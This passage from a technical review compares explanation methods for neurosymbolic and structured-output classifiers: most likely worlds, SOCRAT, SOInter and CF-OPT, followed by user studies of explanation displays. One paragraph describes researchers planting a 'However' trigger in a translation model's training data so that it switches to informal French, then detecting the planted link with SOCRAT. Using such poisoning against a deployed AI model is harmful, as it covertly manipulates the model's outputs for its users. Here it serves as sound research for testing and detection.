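The second stage is limited by the size of network a verifier can handle, and recent results are mixed. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma and Urban (2025) computed explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear activations, partly by changing the definition of an explanation to allow for cases the verifier cannot decide. In tests reported in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the earlier method VeriX failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per layer.

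Other researchers look for sufficient reasons in networks that have no symbolic program. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to locate named concepts, such as "harbour", in an image classifier's internal representation. They then erase concepts to find minimal sets that preserve the prediction. They found that one image can have hundreds or thousands of such sets, so they look for those that recur across many images. To avoid testing every combination of concepts, they assume that restoring a concept never turns the classifier away from its original prediction. A neurosymbolic classifier does not need this assumption, because a solver can reason about its rules directly.

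In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples. These classifiers usually explain a prediction by showing the closest matches. In one example, the explanation for "royal penguin" is a royal penguin's beak, but another image with an equally strong match for the beak is classified as an emperor penguin because of its other features. Soria and colleagues instead add information about the matches until that information guarantees the prediction. An explainer that showed only the most confident values in a most likely world could have the same problem, because those values might not be enough for the output.

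### Reducing a most likely world

A minimal sufficient reason depends on the values in a world but not on their probabilities. If the world contains both a red light and a pedestrian, each is a minimal sufficient reason for "stop", even if the network assigns the pedestrian a much lower probability. A most likely world does depend on the probabilities, but it includes values that are irrelevant to the output. The two can be combined by finding the most likely world, reducing it to its minimal sufficient reasons, and showing the most probable of these.

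In the earlier road scene, the most likely world contains both a red light and a pedestrian, with a posterior share of 0.56. It reduces to either the light or the pedestrian, since each is enough for "stop". The light is more probable, with a posterior probability of 0.94. This is the light's probability under the belief, 0.9, divided by the probability of "stop". Dividing by a probability never makes a number smaller, so the result must be at least 0.9 even if the probability of "stop" is unknown. The reduction also removes symbols that the rules never use, which can make a world's share meaninglessly small.

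Finding the world before reducing it matters when the classifier chose its output by total probability. In the earlier example with digits from 0 to 2, the network's top values do not add up to the output 2, so there is nothing to reduce until a search finds (0, 2). Reduction then keeps both digits, as it always does for a complete sum, because changing either digit changes the total.

The pixel stage fails in this case because the network ranks 0 above 2 for the second digit, so no set of pixels can guarantee a reading of 2. Paul and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the output as the result of applying the rules to a single reading of each image.

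Reducing the most likely world does not always give the most probable proof. In the earlier example, A has a probability of 0.4, and B and C have probabilities of 0.6 each. The most probable proof is A, but A is false in the most likely world, so that world reduces to "B and C". If the classifier applied its rules to that world, "B and C" is the faithful explanation.

The most probable reason may not be the one a user wants. Iser's *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* summarises social science research in which people prefer short, general explanations and tend to pick out unusual events, since they often assume that the most probable explanation is already known.

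If even the smallest reason is too long, a designer can relax the guarantee. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, choose a limited number of features that make the classifier's prediction as confident as possible on average, and break ties in favour of the most probable set. On a census dataset with 11 features, a full guarantee needed 39% of the features on average, while about 18% preserved the decision with an average probability of 0.95.

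Applying this idea to symbols requires choosing the probabilities carefully. In the road scene, the belief already gives "stop" a probability of 0.96 before any symbol is fixed, so an empty explanation would pass a 95% threshold. A designer should instead measure sufficiency over typical scenes, where "stop" is less certain.

Reduction can also hide perception errors. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a Scallop system that misjudged the size of an object in an image but still answered a question correctly, because its program ignored that object. A minimal sufficient reason would omit the wrong size, which a complete world would include. The shorter explanation is better for a user who only wants to know why the system gave this answer, but a developer looking for perception errors should keep the whole world.

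## Comparing with attribution and counterfactual methods for structured outputs

A path, a translated sentence and a segmented image are all structured outputs. A user may ask about one part of the output ("Why does the route turn left here?") or the whole ("Why this route?"). The parts also constrain one another. For example, the steps of a path have to connect, so a rocky patch in one corner of a map can move the path in the opposite corner. Many explanation methods score input features by their effect on a single number, which a structured output does not provide.

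A most likely world explains all parts of a structured output at once, because the same world has to produce the whole output, but this kind of explanation requires symbols and rules. Without these, researchers have tried linking parts of the input to parts of the output, selecting the input features that matter for one part of the output, and changing the input until the output changes.

### A choice between two tiles

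Suppose a traveller can cross a map by a top tile or a bottom tile and takes the one with the lower cost. The perception network gives the top tile a cost of 1.2 with probability 0.7 and 7.7 with probability 0.3. It gives the bottom tile a cost of 5.3 with probability 0.8 and 0.8 with probability 0.2.

| Top cost | Bottom cost | Probability | Output | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 0.56 | top | 100% |
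| 7.7 | 5.3 | 0.24 | bottom | 55% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | bottom | 32% |
| 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.06 | bottom | 14% |

The classifier outputs "top", and only one world, (1.2, 5.3), is consistent with that. If the user asks why it did not choose the bottom tile, a program can find the most likely world for "bottom", which is (7.7, 5.3), and compare the two. Only the top tile's cost differs, so the most likely way for the output to be "bottom" is for the top tile to have a high cost. In the second most likely world for "bottom", with a share of 32%, the bottom tile has a low cost instead.

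The comparison includes only necessary differences if the symbols are independent, there are no ties, and the original world is the most probable one overall. Every symbol in the original world then has its most probable value, so undoing any change in the alternative world would make that world more probable. If the resulting world still gave the alternative output, the search would have returned it instead. The comparison therefore leaves out symbols that the rules don't use. If the classifier chose its output by total probability, the original world may contain less probable values, and the comparison can include unnecessary differences.

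### Linking parts of the input and output

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduced SOCRAT, a method that explains outputs such as translated sentences. It only needs to run the model on new inputs.

SOCRAT varies the input with a variational autoencoder (VAE). This neural network compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and reconstructs the input from it. Small random changes to the code usually produce similar sentences. For example, "Students said they looked forward to his class" became "Some students said they really went to his class". Larger changes can produce nonsense, such as "What having they: visit to his language?"

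The model then translates every variation, and SOCRAT estimates how each original input word affects the chance that output word j appears:

P(word j appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼz₁ + … + θₙⱼzₙ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if input word i is still present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A large θᵢⱼ means a strong link between input word i and output word j. SOCRAT also estimates the uncertainty of each link. Allowing for that uncertainty, it divides the words into groups so that the links between groups have as little total weight as possible. The user sees the most self-contained groups first.

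One test of SOCRAT used a pronunciation dictionary as the model, and the task was to infer which letters produce which sounds. On 100 words that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had labelled by hand, SOCRAT's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested SOCRAT on a translation system in which they had planted a bias. They took about 6,000 pairs of English and French sentences in which the French was informal, and added "However" to the start of the English. They trained the system on these and a million pairs whose English did not contain the word. The system then translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu", but switched to the formal register when "However" was removed. SOCRAT linked "However" to "tu". This is stronger evidence than a plausible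 explanation of an ordinary translation, because the researchers knew what SOCRAT should find. They then applied SOCRAT to Microsoft's commercial translator, where it linked "doctor" to masculine French words and "charming" to the feminine "danseuse".

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe these links as causal. However, the regression cannot separate the effects of two words that the VAE always changes together, and it assumes that the effects of words are additive.

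Later methods are designed for large language models and their long inputs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, which first scores whole sentences of the input, then phrases or words within selected sentences. The number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of units. MExGen reduces the output to a single number, either the probability of the original output given the altered input or the similarity of the new output to the original. In tests on summaries and answers to questions, it identified influential parts of the input more reliably than existing versions of SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one input. However, a single number for the whole output loses SOCRAT's links between individual parts of the input and output.

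Language models also generate text piece by piece, so an early piece of an answer can affect later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each generated piece depends on every earlier piece, and averages these scores by sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) covers models that read both images and text. It counts both the input's direct contributions and those that pass through intermediate reasoning, and the user can ask about anything from one word to the whole response.

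For the choice between tiles, SOCRAT would need a VAE for maps. It would probably link both tiles to the output "top", because a top tile that looks low-cost and a bottom tile that looks high-cost both favour that output. On a larger map, it could group regions with the parts of the path that depend on them. Its explanations would not include any costs.

### Selecting features for one part of the output

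SOInter, which Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022), in *SOInter*, introduced, looks for the input features that matter most for one output variable. Some features act on that variable only through other outputs. In one of their artificial tasks, the model chooses two outputs, y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1, to make this expression as small as possible:

(x₁y₁ + x₄)(1 − y₂) + (x₂(1 − y₁) + x₃)y₂

The input x₄ never multiplies y₁, but changing x₄ can still change the best value of y₁ by changing the best value of y₂. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are −1 and x₃ is 0. When x₄ changes from 1 to −1, the best outputs change from y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1 to y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

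SOInter trains an explainer network to choose a fixed number of features. It sets all the others to zero and runs the model on this masked input. If the explainer has chosen well, the target output stays the same. The model is a black box, so this comparison alone does not show how to adjust the explainer. SOInter therefore also trains an energy network E, which learns to give low values to combinations of inputs and outputs that the model would produce. The explainer's loss is

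L = max(0, E(x̃, ỹ′) − E(x̃, ỹ) + m)

where x̃ is the masked input, ỹ is the model's output for it, ỹ′ is the same output with the target variable reset to its original value, and m is a constant margin. If masking has changed the target, the original value will usually fit badly with the other outputs, so the energy and the loss rise.

On artificial data with 5 to 20 inputs, SOInter identified the four relevant inputs more accurately overall than LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X, another trained explainer. The evidence from real data is weaker, and Seyyedsalehi and colleagues did not report the other explainers' scores on it. Using only the 150 features that SOInter selected gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.261, compared with 0.057 for 150 random features. In a publication-tagging task, SOInter selected words including "games", "video" and "educational" for the tag "games",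 while its list for "electrochemistry" began with "review", "quantum" and "networks".

SOInter argues that earlier methods ignore the correlations between outputs. This is only partly true, because LIME and SHAP run the whole model and would also detect the effect of x₄ on y₁. SOInter adds information from the other outputs while training the explainer.

SHAP cannot combine outputs in this way without giving up one of four requirements behind Shapley values: the scores add up to the total effect, features with identical contributions get equal scores, features without any effect get zero, and the scores for a sum of two payoffs are the sums of their separate scores. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method that meets all four must score each output separately. A user who wants SHAP scores for a path can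 therefore either get a set of scores for each tile on it or choose one number that summarises the path and explain that.

An explanation can be misleading depending on which number it explains, as Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) show in *Attribution Through the Decoder* for networks that predict directions and rotations. Such a network produces coordinates, and a fixed calculation called the decoder converts them into the prediction. For a direction, the decoder discards the length of the arrow that the coordinates describe. Explanations usually target the raw coordinates, so they can credit inputs that affect only the length. In artificial images where one half determined the direction and the other only the length, a standard method put 72% of its scores on the irrelevant half.

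Ignoring the length is not enough, however. A common target is the sum of the coordinates. For an arrow of fixed length in the plane, this sum is greatest at 45 degrees, where a small turn hardly changes it. An explanation of the sum would miss inputs that turn the arrow. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every fixed, smooth choice of a single number has such blind points. Their method instead follows all the ways in which the prediction can move. In a task of estimating how objects are rotated, they deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved:

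| Target of the explanation | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Sum of the coordinates | 48.9° |
| A single number unaffected by what the decoder discards | 49.2° |
| All the ways the prediction can move | 63.0° |

The results on other tasks were mixed. For estimating where a person is looking, their method beat the coordinate sum when they deleted few pixels. Covering patches of the image one at a time did better still, but they tested this on only one trained network.

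Paths have a similar problem, since doubling every tile's cost leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged. Explaining the total cost would credit pixels that only scale up every tile's predicted cost without changing the path. The proofs do not cover paths because they assume a smooth decoder, while the output of a shortest-path program changes abruptly from one path to another.

In the example, SOInter could train an explainer for "the path uses the top tile" and return, say, the ten most important pixels. These would probably come from both tiles, but would not show whether either tile looked cheap or expensive. The masked pixels turn black, and the perception network may misread a partly black tile. Covering every tile in a 12×12 map would take 144 explainers.

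### Changing the input until the output changes

A counterfactual explanation shows why a system did not choose a given alternative output by providing an input for which it would have preferred that alternative. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) defines two versions for systems that predict costs and then choose the option with the lowest cost. For paths, a relative explanation is an input that makes the user's alternative path cost no more than the original one. An absolute explanation is an input that gives the alternative the lowest cost of all paths. Neither is guaranteed to exist. For example, an alternative that includes every tile of the original path plus some others always costs more.

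Their algorithms worked for simpler models, such as random forests. In *CF-OPT*, Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deep neural networks and tested it on maps from the game Warcraft, which A-NeSI's path-planning task also uses. They added a version for users who have no alternative in mind. Let θ(x) be the costs that the network predicts for map x, and let y be a vector with a one for each tile on a path and a zero for every other tile, so that θ(x)·y is the path's total cost. The original path is y₀ and the user's alternative is y′.

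| Type | Condition on the new map x |
|---|---|
| Relative | θ(x)·y′ ≤ θ(x)·y₀ |
| Absolute | θ(x)·y′ ≤ θ(x)·y for every path y |
| ε-explanation | θ(x)·y₀ is at least (1 + ε) times the cost of the cheapest path |

The new map should be as close as possible to the original. When Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues searched the pixels directly, they got maps that looked unchanged but had a different path. These are adversarial examples, in which tiny changes fool the network, and they explain nothing to a person. CF-OPT therefore searches the latent codes of a VAE trained on Warcraft maps. It minimizes

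‖x₀ − d(z)‖² + β(‖z‖ − √n)²

while meeting the chosen condition. Here x₀ is the original map, z is a latent code of n = 64 numbers, and d(z) is the map that the VAE produces from it. The second term, with weight β, keeps the length of the code close to 8, as it is for most real maps. They also trained the VAE to preserve the predicted costs, because otherwise merely reconstructing a map could change its cheapest path.

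In one example, the path with the lowest total weight ran alongside a mountain to the bottom of the map, and the user's alternative crossed the mountain diagonally. CF-OPT extended the mountain to the bottom edge and left the rest of the map unchanged, which gave the original path a higher total weight than the alternative.

The plausibility test passed each map through a VAE and measured how good the new path remained on the reconstructed map, since adversarial changes tend to disappear in reconstruction. The test distinguished CF-OPT's maps from those of the direct pixel search. However, it favours maps that a VAE can reproduce, and CF-OPT uses a VAE to make its maps. The evaluation did not include human judgments of the maps. CF-OPT can also miss the closest map, because its search stops where no small change gives an improvement. It requires continuous inputs and a network whose gradients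 it can compute.

*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) later compared five search methods on a Warcraft map, but did not include CF-OPT's own algorithm. The target was a changed map on which the original path cost at least 1.5 times as much as the alternative. A hybrid of the techniques behind adversarial examples and a gradient-free search gave the best result. Its main change was a narrow gorge where the alternative path crossed the mountain. All five methods fell slightly short of the target in their worst runs, with cost ratios between 1.36 and 1.48.

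Other research changes the numbers given to the optimisation program, such as the tile costs, instead of the image. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) found that computing relative explanations takes about as long as solving the original problem. Weak explanations require at least one optimal solution to have the property the user asks about, and strong explanations require all optimal solutions to have it. Both appear to be intractable. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) studies both kinds for problems with whole-number variables, and *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) continues this work.

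These methods are the most similar to a contrast between two most likely worlds, since both look for costs that would make another path the best. Their results can differ because these methods minimize the change in costs, while the contrast maximizes the probability of the world. In the example, the smallest change between allowed costs lowers the bottom tile from 5.3 to 0.8, a difference of 4.5. Raising the top tile from 1.2 to 7.7 is a larger change, of 6.5, but the resulting world is more probable, at 0.24 against 0.14. The smaller change suits a user who wants to know how little would have altered the decision, while the more probable world suits one who suspects that the network misread a tile and wants to know which.

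CF-OPT would return a new map for this case. CF-OPT needs one cost per tile, so a developer could use the expected costs, which are 3.15 for the top tile and 4.40 for the bottom. The new map might show a slightly rockier top tile, since raising the probability that this tile costs 7.7 from 0.30 to 0.49 would make the expected costs about equal. The tile would not have to look clearly expensive, whereas it is expensive in the most likely world for "bottom".

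### How the methods compare

| | Most likely world | SOCRAT | SOInter | CF-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Belief and rules | Ability to run the model; a way to vary inputs | Ability to run the model; many sample inputs | Gradients of the network; the optimisation program; a trained VAE |
| Vocabulary | Named symbols | Groups of input and output parts | Input features | A complete new input |
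| Guarantee | If exact, no consistent world is more probable | None | None | A returned input meets the condition, but a closer one may exist |
| Cost | Depends on the rules; NP-hard in general | 50 to 100 model runs in most tests, then a partitioning problem | Training for each output variable, then one pass per input | Up to 3,000 search steps in the map tests |
| Question answered | Which symbol values best account for this output? | Which parts of the input go with which parts of the output? | Which features mattered for this part? | What similar input would have favoured another output? |

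A most likely world cannot explain the outputs of a system without symbols or rules, such as an ordinary translation system, but SOCRAT and its successors can. Even when a system has symbols, the world does not show which pixels mattered. It can show that the top tile has a cost of 1.2, but not what in the image led to such a low cost. To find that out, a developer could add a pixel stage like that of Paul and colleagues.

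A most likely world also cannot reveal that the network has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol, but a map from CF-OPT might, because it shows what kind of terrain the network scores as hard to cross.

A most likely world is easy to check against the rules. A counterfactual map is also easy to check by running the classifier on it, and SOInter's selection of features is easy to check by masking the others. SOCRAT's links have no equally direct test.

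None of the papers that introduced A-NeSI, SOCRAT, SOInter and CF-OPT directly compares most likely worlds with the other explanations. Van Krieken and colleagues compared only accuracy and speed. It therefore seems unknown which method helps users more on the same task. Warcraft maps would suit this comparison because their true tile costs are known and CF-OPT already works on them. A-NeSI has no trained explanation model for paths, so researchers would have to find the most likely worlds by search, probably on small maps.

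## Presenting a world to a user

After computing and checking a most likely world, a designer has to decide how to show it. For the sum 2 in the example with digits from 0 to 2, the display could show only "0 and 2". It could also list all three pairs of digits with their posterior shares, explain why the answer was not 1, or state how often the network misreads a digit.

There is little direct evidence about which display helps users most. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations. It describes studies with human participants as scarce and recommends them for high-stakes uses. The closest evidence comes from experiments with related explanations, such as logical rules and lists of detected features.

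### A full world or a shorter one

A full world lets the user rerun the rules and compare every value with the input, but it can be long. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment in which longer explanations made 100 participants slower and less satisfied. It also cites a study of 36 people who preferred too many explanations to too few, so users may want more explanation than is helpful.

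A designer can shorten a world by removing values or grouping them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested both with 99 participants. The participants learned rules about invented properties of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as which cacti grow slowly. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw complete explanations. The others saw explanations with some details grouped ("water or mud"), with some details removed, or with both changes.

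| Measure | Overall effect | Significant differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p = 0.049 | Grouping, with or without removal, beat the complete explanation |
| Answer time | p = 0.001 | Grouping with removal was faster than the complete explanation and than grouping alone |
| Confidence | p = 0.19 | None |

Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy or speed, but only 15 people saw that version, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The other groups had 19, 19 and 44 members, so the four groups add up to 97 people rather than the reported 99. The result needs repeating because the groups were small and unequal, and the p-value for the overall effect on accuracy was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also rated all four versions about equally useful, so users' ratings might not identify the display that helps them most.

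The explanations came from hand-written rules, so no neural network could misread a symbol. Participants also had to learn a rule, whereas a classifier's user usually wants to judge a single output.

Removal in the study also differs from reducing a world to a minimal sufficient reason. In one of its examples, a flower has a scent only if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers considered have spiky leaves, so the shortened explanation omits that detail, but a minimal sufficient reason would keep it because the rule requires it. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that omitting such shared details may have made it harder for participants to apply the rule to new cases. Their grouping is closer to merging symbol values that the rules treat alike, so the experiment supports merging more directly than reduction.

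Shortening an explanation may matter most when it contains more than people can keep in mind. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players compete for islands and resources. During training, some participants saw only the correct moves, while others also saw explanations generated from rules that a program had learned. The main comparison had 29 people in each group.

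| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | No significant effect |
| Winnable in two moves | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", in which an explanation is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The rule for three moves had seven clauses, but participants from the general public struggled to describe strategies with more than two clauses. For one move, following the rule was no easier than looking for the winning move. The evidence is limited, because the comparison included only people with middling initial scores, and three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

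By analogy, a world with 900 tile costs is too long to help most users. A world for a single-digit sum may save them no effort, because they can look at the two images and add the digits themselves. In that case, the world is mainly useful for finding a misread digit.

A reasonable compromise is to show the minimal sufficient reason first and let the user open the full world. Users who do not open it may miss a false value outside that reason.

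### One world or several

A single world is quick to read and gives the user one definite claim to check. But if the display shows only "0 and 2", the user cannot know that this pair has a share of 42%. Listing "0 and 2 (42%), 2 and 0 (36%), 1 and 1 (22%)" shows the uncertainty. Stan and colleagues recommend that explanation interfaces report both uncertainty and what the explanation covers.

Users can easily misread a share, because the 42% applies only if the sum really is 2. A more accurate label would be "If the sum is 2, the network's estimates give this pair a 42% chance", though the 42% is only as accurate as those estimates.

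With many symbols, even the most likely worlds may each have a tiny share of the probability. The display could then show the top world and mark the symbols whose values differ in the next most likely worlds, or it could show each symbol's probability given the output. In the road scene where the belief gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.6, the probabilities given the output "stop" would be 94% for the red light and 62.5% for the pedestrian.

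Separate percentages don't show how symbols depend on each other. For the earlier ensemble, split evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", showing "red light 50%, pedestrian 50%" would suggest that both might be present, although that has zero probability under the belief. Showing the two worlds avoids this. None of the user studies described here tested a list of complete worlds with their shares, so the argument for showing one is based on what the numbers mean, not on evidence that people use them well.

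### A statement, a contrast or an argument

"The classifier read the digits as 0 and 2" suits a user who asks where the answer came from, but a user who asks why the answer was not 1 needs an explanation that contrasts the two answers. According to Saribatur and colleagues, it is well established in cognitive science that people prefer simple, contrastive explanations to exhaustive ones.

Choosing the world for the other output is difficult. The most likely world for the sum 1 is (1, 0), with a probability of 0.12, but it differs from (0, 2) in both digits, which makes the contrast hard to follow. The world (0, 1) is slightly less likely, at 0.10, but differs only in the second digit. A designer who prefers this simpler contrast should label it as a similar world that gives 1, not as the most likely one. A contrast also omits every value the two worlds share, so the user won't see a symbol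 that is wrong in both.

Neither form explains why the search returned one world rather than another. In *Explaining the Most Probable Explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and van Eekelen (2018) proposed explaining a Bayesian network's most probable explanation with argumentation theory, which studies how reasons support or oppose a claim. For the sum 2, an argument could run: "The second digit looks slightly more like a 0 than a 2. But if it were a 0, the first digit would have to be a 2, and that pair is less probable." This tells the user why the explanation contains a value the network did not rank first for that image, which would otherwise be puzzling.

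A fluent argument can make a narrow preference sound decisive, so it should include the probabilities of the two pairs, 0.14 and 0.12.

A display can also let users create their own contrasts by changing a symbol and seeing the new output. Several studies have tested this kind of display and measured how often people notice wrong symbols.

### Whether users notice wrong symbols

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 participants in total. Like a neurosymbolic classifier, a concept bottleneck model uses a network to detect named symbols and a second stage to compute the output from them. In these experiments, the second stage was a weighted sum learned from data, not a set of known rules.

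In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using symbols such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow, using symbols such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Output only | 81% | 79% |
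| Output and fixed symbols | 83% | 82% |
| Output and symbols that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding symbols to the output did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy in either experiment, but it did help with some errors. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed symbols were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the output.

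The instructions asked participants who could change the symbols to correct any they disagreed with, even if they accepted the output. These are the proportions they changed:

| | Wrong symbols changed | Correct symbols changed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% |

Participants were therefore more likely to change a symbol when it was wrong, but they left most wrong symbols unchanged. About a third of participants never changed any. Some may have noticed errors without correcting them, so the figures could understate how much people noticed.

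The kind of symbol probably matters too. When two of the researchers labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow symbols but only 74% of the email symbols. If two people who know the definitions disagree about a symbol, a user has little chance of telling whether the network got it right. Participants who changed at least one symbol for a sparrow classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none. There was no such difference for emails. Participants who chose to change symbols may have been more motivated, so the sparrow result does not prove that changing symbols improved accuracy.

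Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a similar system to 12 people with expertise in dermatology. The model classified 70% of the images correctly. When participants adjusted no symbols, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When they adjusted symbols, they agreed with its original output only 66% of the time, but they may have adjusted symbols mainly when they already doubted the model. Those who made adjustments were about as accurate overall as the others (79% against 78%).

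In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate model. When participants changed symbols, the less accurate model's advice improved or stayed about as good, but the more accurate model's advice tended to get worse. Across both experiments, Furby and colleagues found that changes often made the symbols more accurate without a matching improvement in the output. They take this as a sign that the models mostly did not weigh the symbols as people did. A neurosymbolic classifier has an advantage here because its output follows from the corrected symbols by rules the user can read, although the user still has to notice the error.

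People seem to notice errors more readily when the symbol obviously matters. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous and explained each judgment with fragments of similar images. Participants gave clearly lower ratings when the fragments misrepresented where people were in relation to the tracks, but were less sensitive to errors about what the people were doing. They also did not credit useful generalisation, rating fragments that showed varied actions in the right place about as low as fragments that showed one wrong action. Grouping did help in the plant experiment, where the groups appeared in words, whereas Müller's participants had to infer them from pictures. A designer who groups values should therefore name the group.

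Wrong symbols can also make users reject a correct output. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked only at images the model had classified correctly. Participants who saw fixed symbols tended to reject the correct output more often when more symbols were wrong. Among participants who could change the symbols, wrong symbols made almost no difference. The trend in the fixed-symbol group was not significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was (p = 0.042). Each image had at most two wrong symbols, so the analysis provides little evidence about a classifier whose symbols are often wrong.

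A future test of most likely worlds should count the mistakes that an explanation encourages, as well as ask whether people like it. For example, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an explanation misleading if a user finds it at least partly helpful but wrongly judges whether the prediction is correct. In a study with 32 participants, 3.1% of the responses to its concept-based system met this definition.

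### Saying whether the symbols have been tested

Since users miss most wrong symbols even when they can see the input, a display should state what is known about the symbols' reliability. This matters more when the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, because the output can then be right and the share high while the symbols are wrong. A useful note would be specific, such as "In 500 labelled daytime images, the network detected red lights correctly in 97% of cases. Nobody has tested it at night." Without a test, the display could say "The name 'red light' is the designer's label, and nobody has checked it against labelled images."

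Stan and colleagues say that aligning named concepts with a network's internal representations is often a bottleneck. They report that successful systems typically use a small vocabulary relevant to the task, which also makes it more practical to report a test result for each symbol.

The main risk of such a note is that users may apply it too broadly. A 97% success rate for red lights does not apply to pedestrians, and a general badge such as "symbols tested" would encourage that mistake. A warning can instead lead users to dismiss correct outputs. The experiments above tested neither kind of note, so a designer should try the wording on users before relying on it.

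If a symbol has failed its test, or the world did not contribute to the output, it may be better to show no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 participants, some of whom saw maps that highlighted visually striking image regions but carried no information about the classifier. These participants were worse at predicting its decisions than those who saw no explanation. Marra and colleagues regard an explanation as optional when users already trust a model enough.

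### What a user may infer

Suppose the road-scene classifier displays "Stop: red light, no pedestrian (posterior share 97%)". The table shows which conclusions a user may draw.

| Conclusion | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| The rules give "stop" for a red light without a pedestrian | Yes, and the user can check it |
| No other world that gives "stop" is more probable under the belief | Yes, if an exact search found this world |
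| The classifier said "stop" because it read the scene this way | Yes, if it applied the rules to this world; only in part if it added up the probabilities of many worlds |
| The absence of a pedestrian helped to produce "stop" | No, because a full world includes values that made no difference |
| The scene contains a red light | Only if tests on similar images have shown that the network detects red lights reliably |
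| There is a 97% chance that this description is true | Only if the output is correct and tests have shown that such shares are accurate |
| The network responded to the lamp of a traffic light | No, because the world does not show which pixels mattered |

A user should also not infer from a wrong world that the output is wrong. If the scene contains a pedestrian and no traffic light, both parts of the description are false, but "stop" is still the right answer. A user who notices that there is no traffic light should distrust the explanation, but check the crossing before overruling the classifier.
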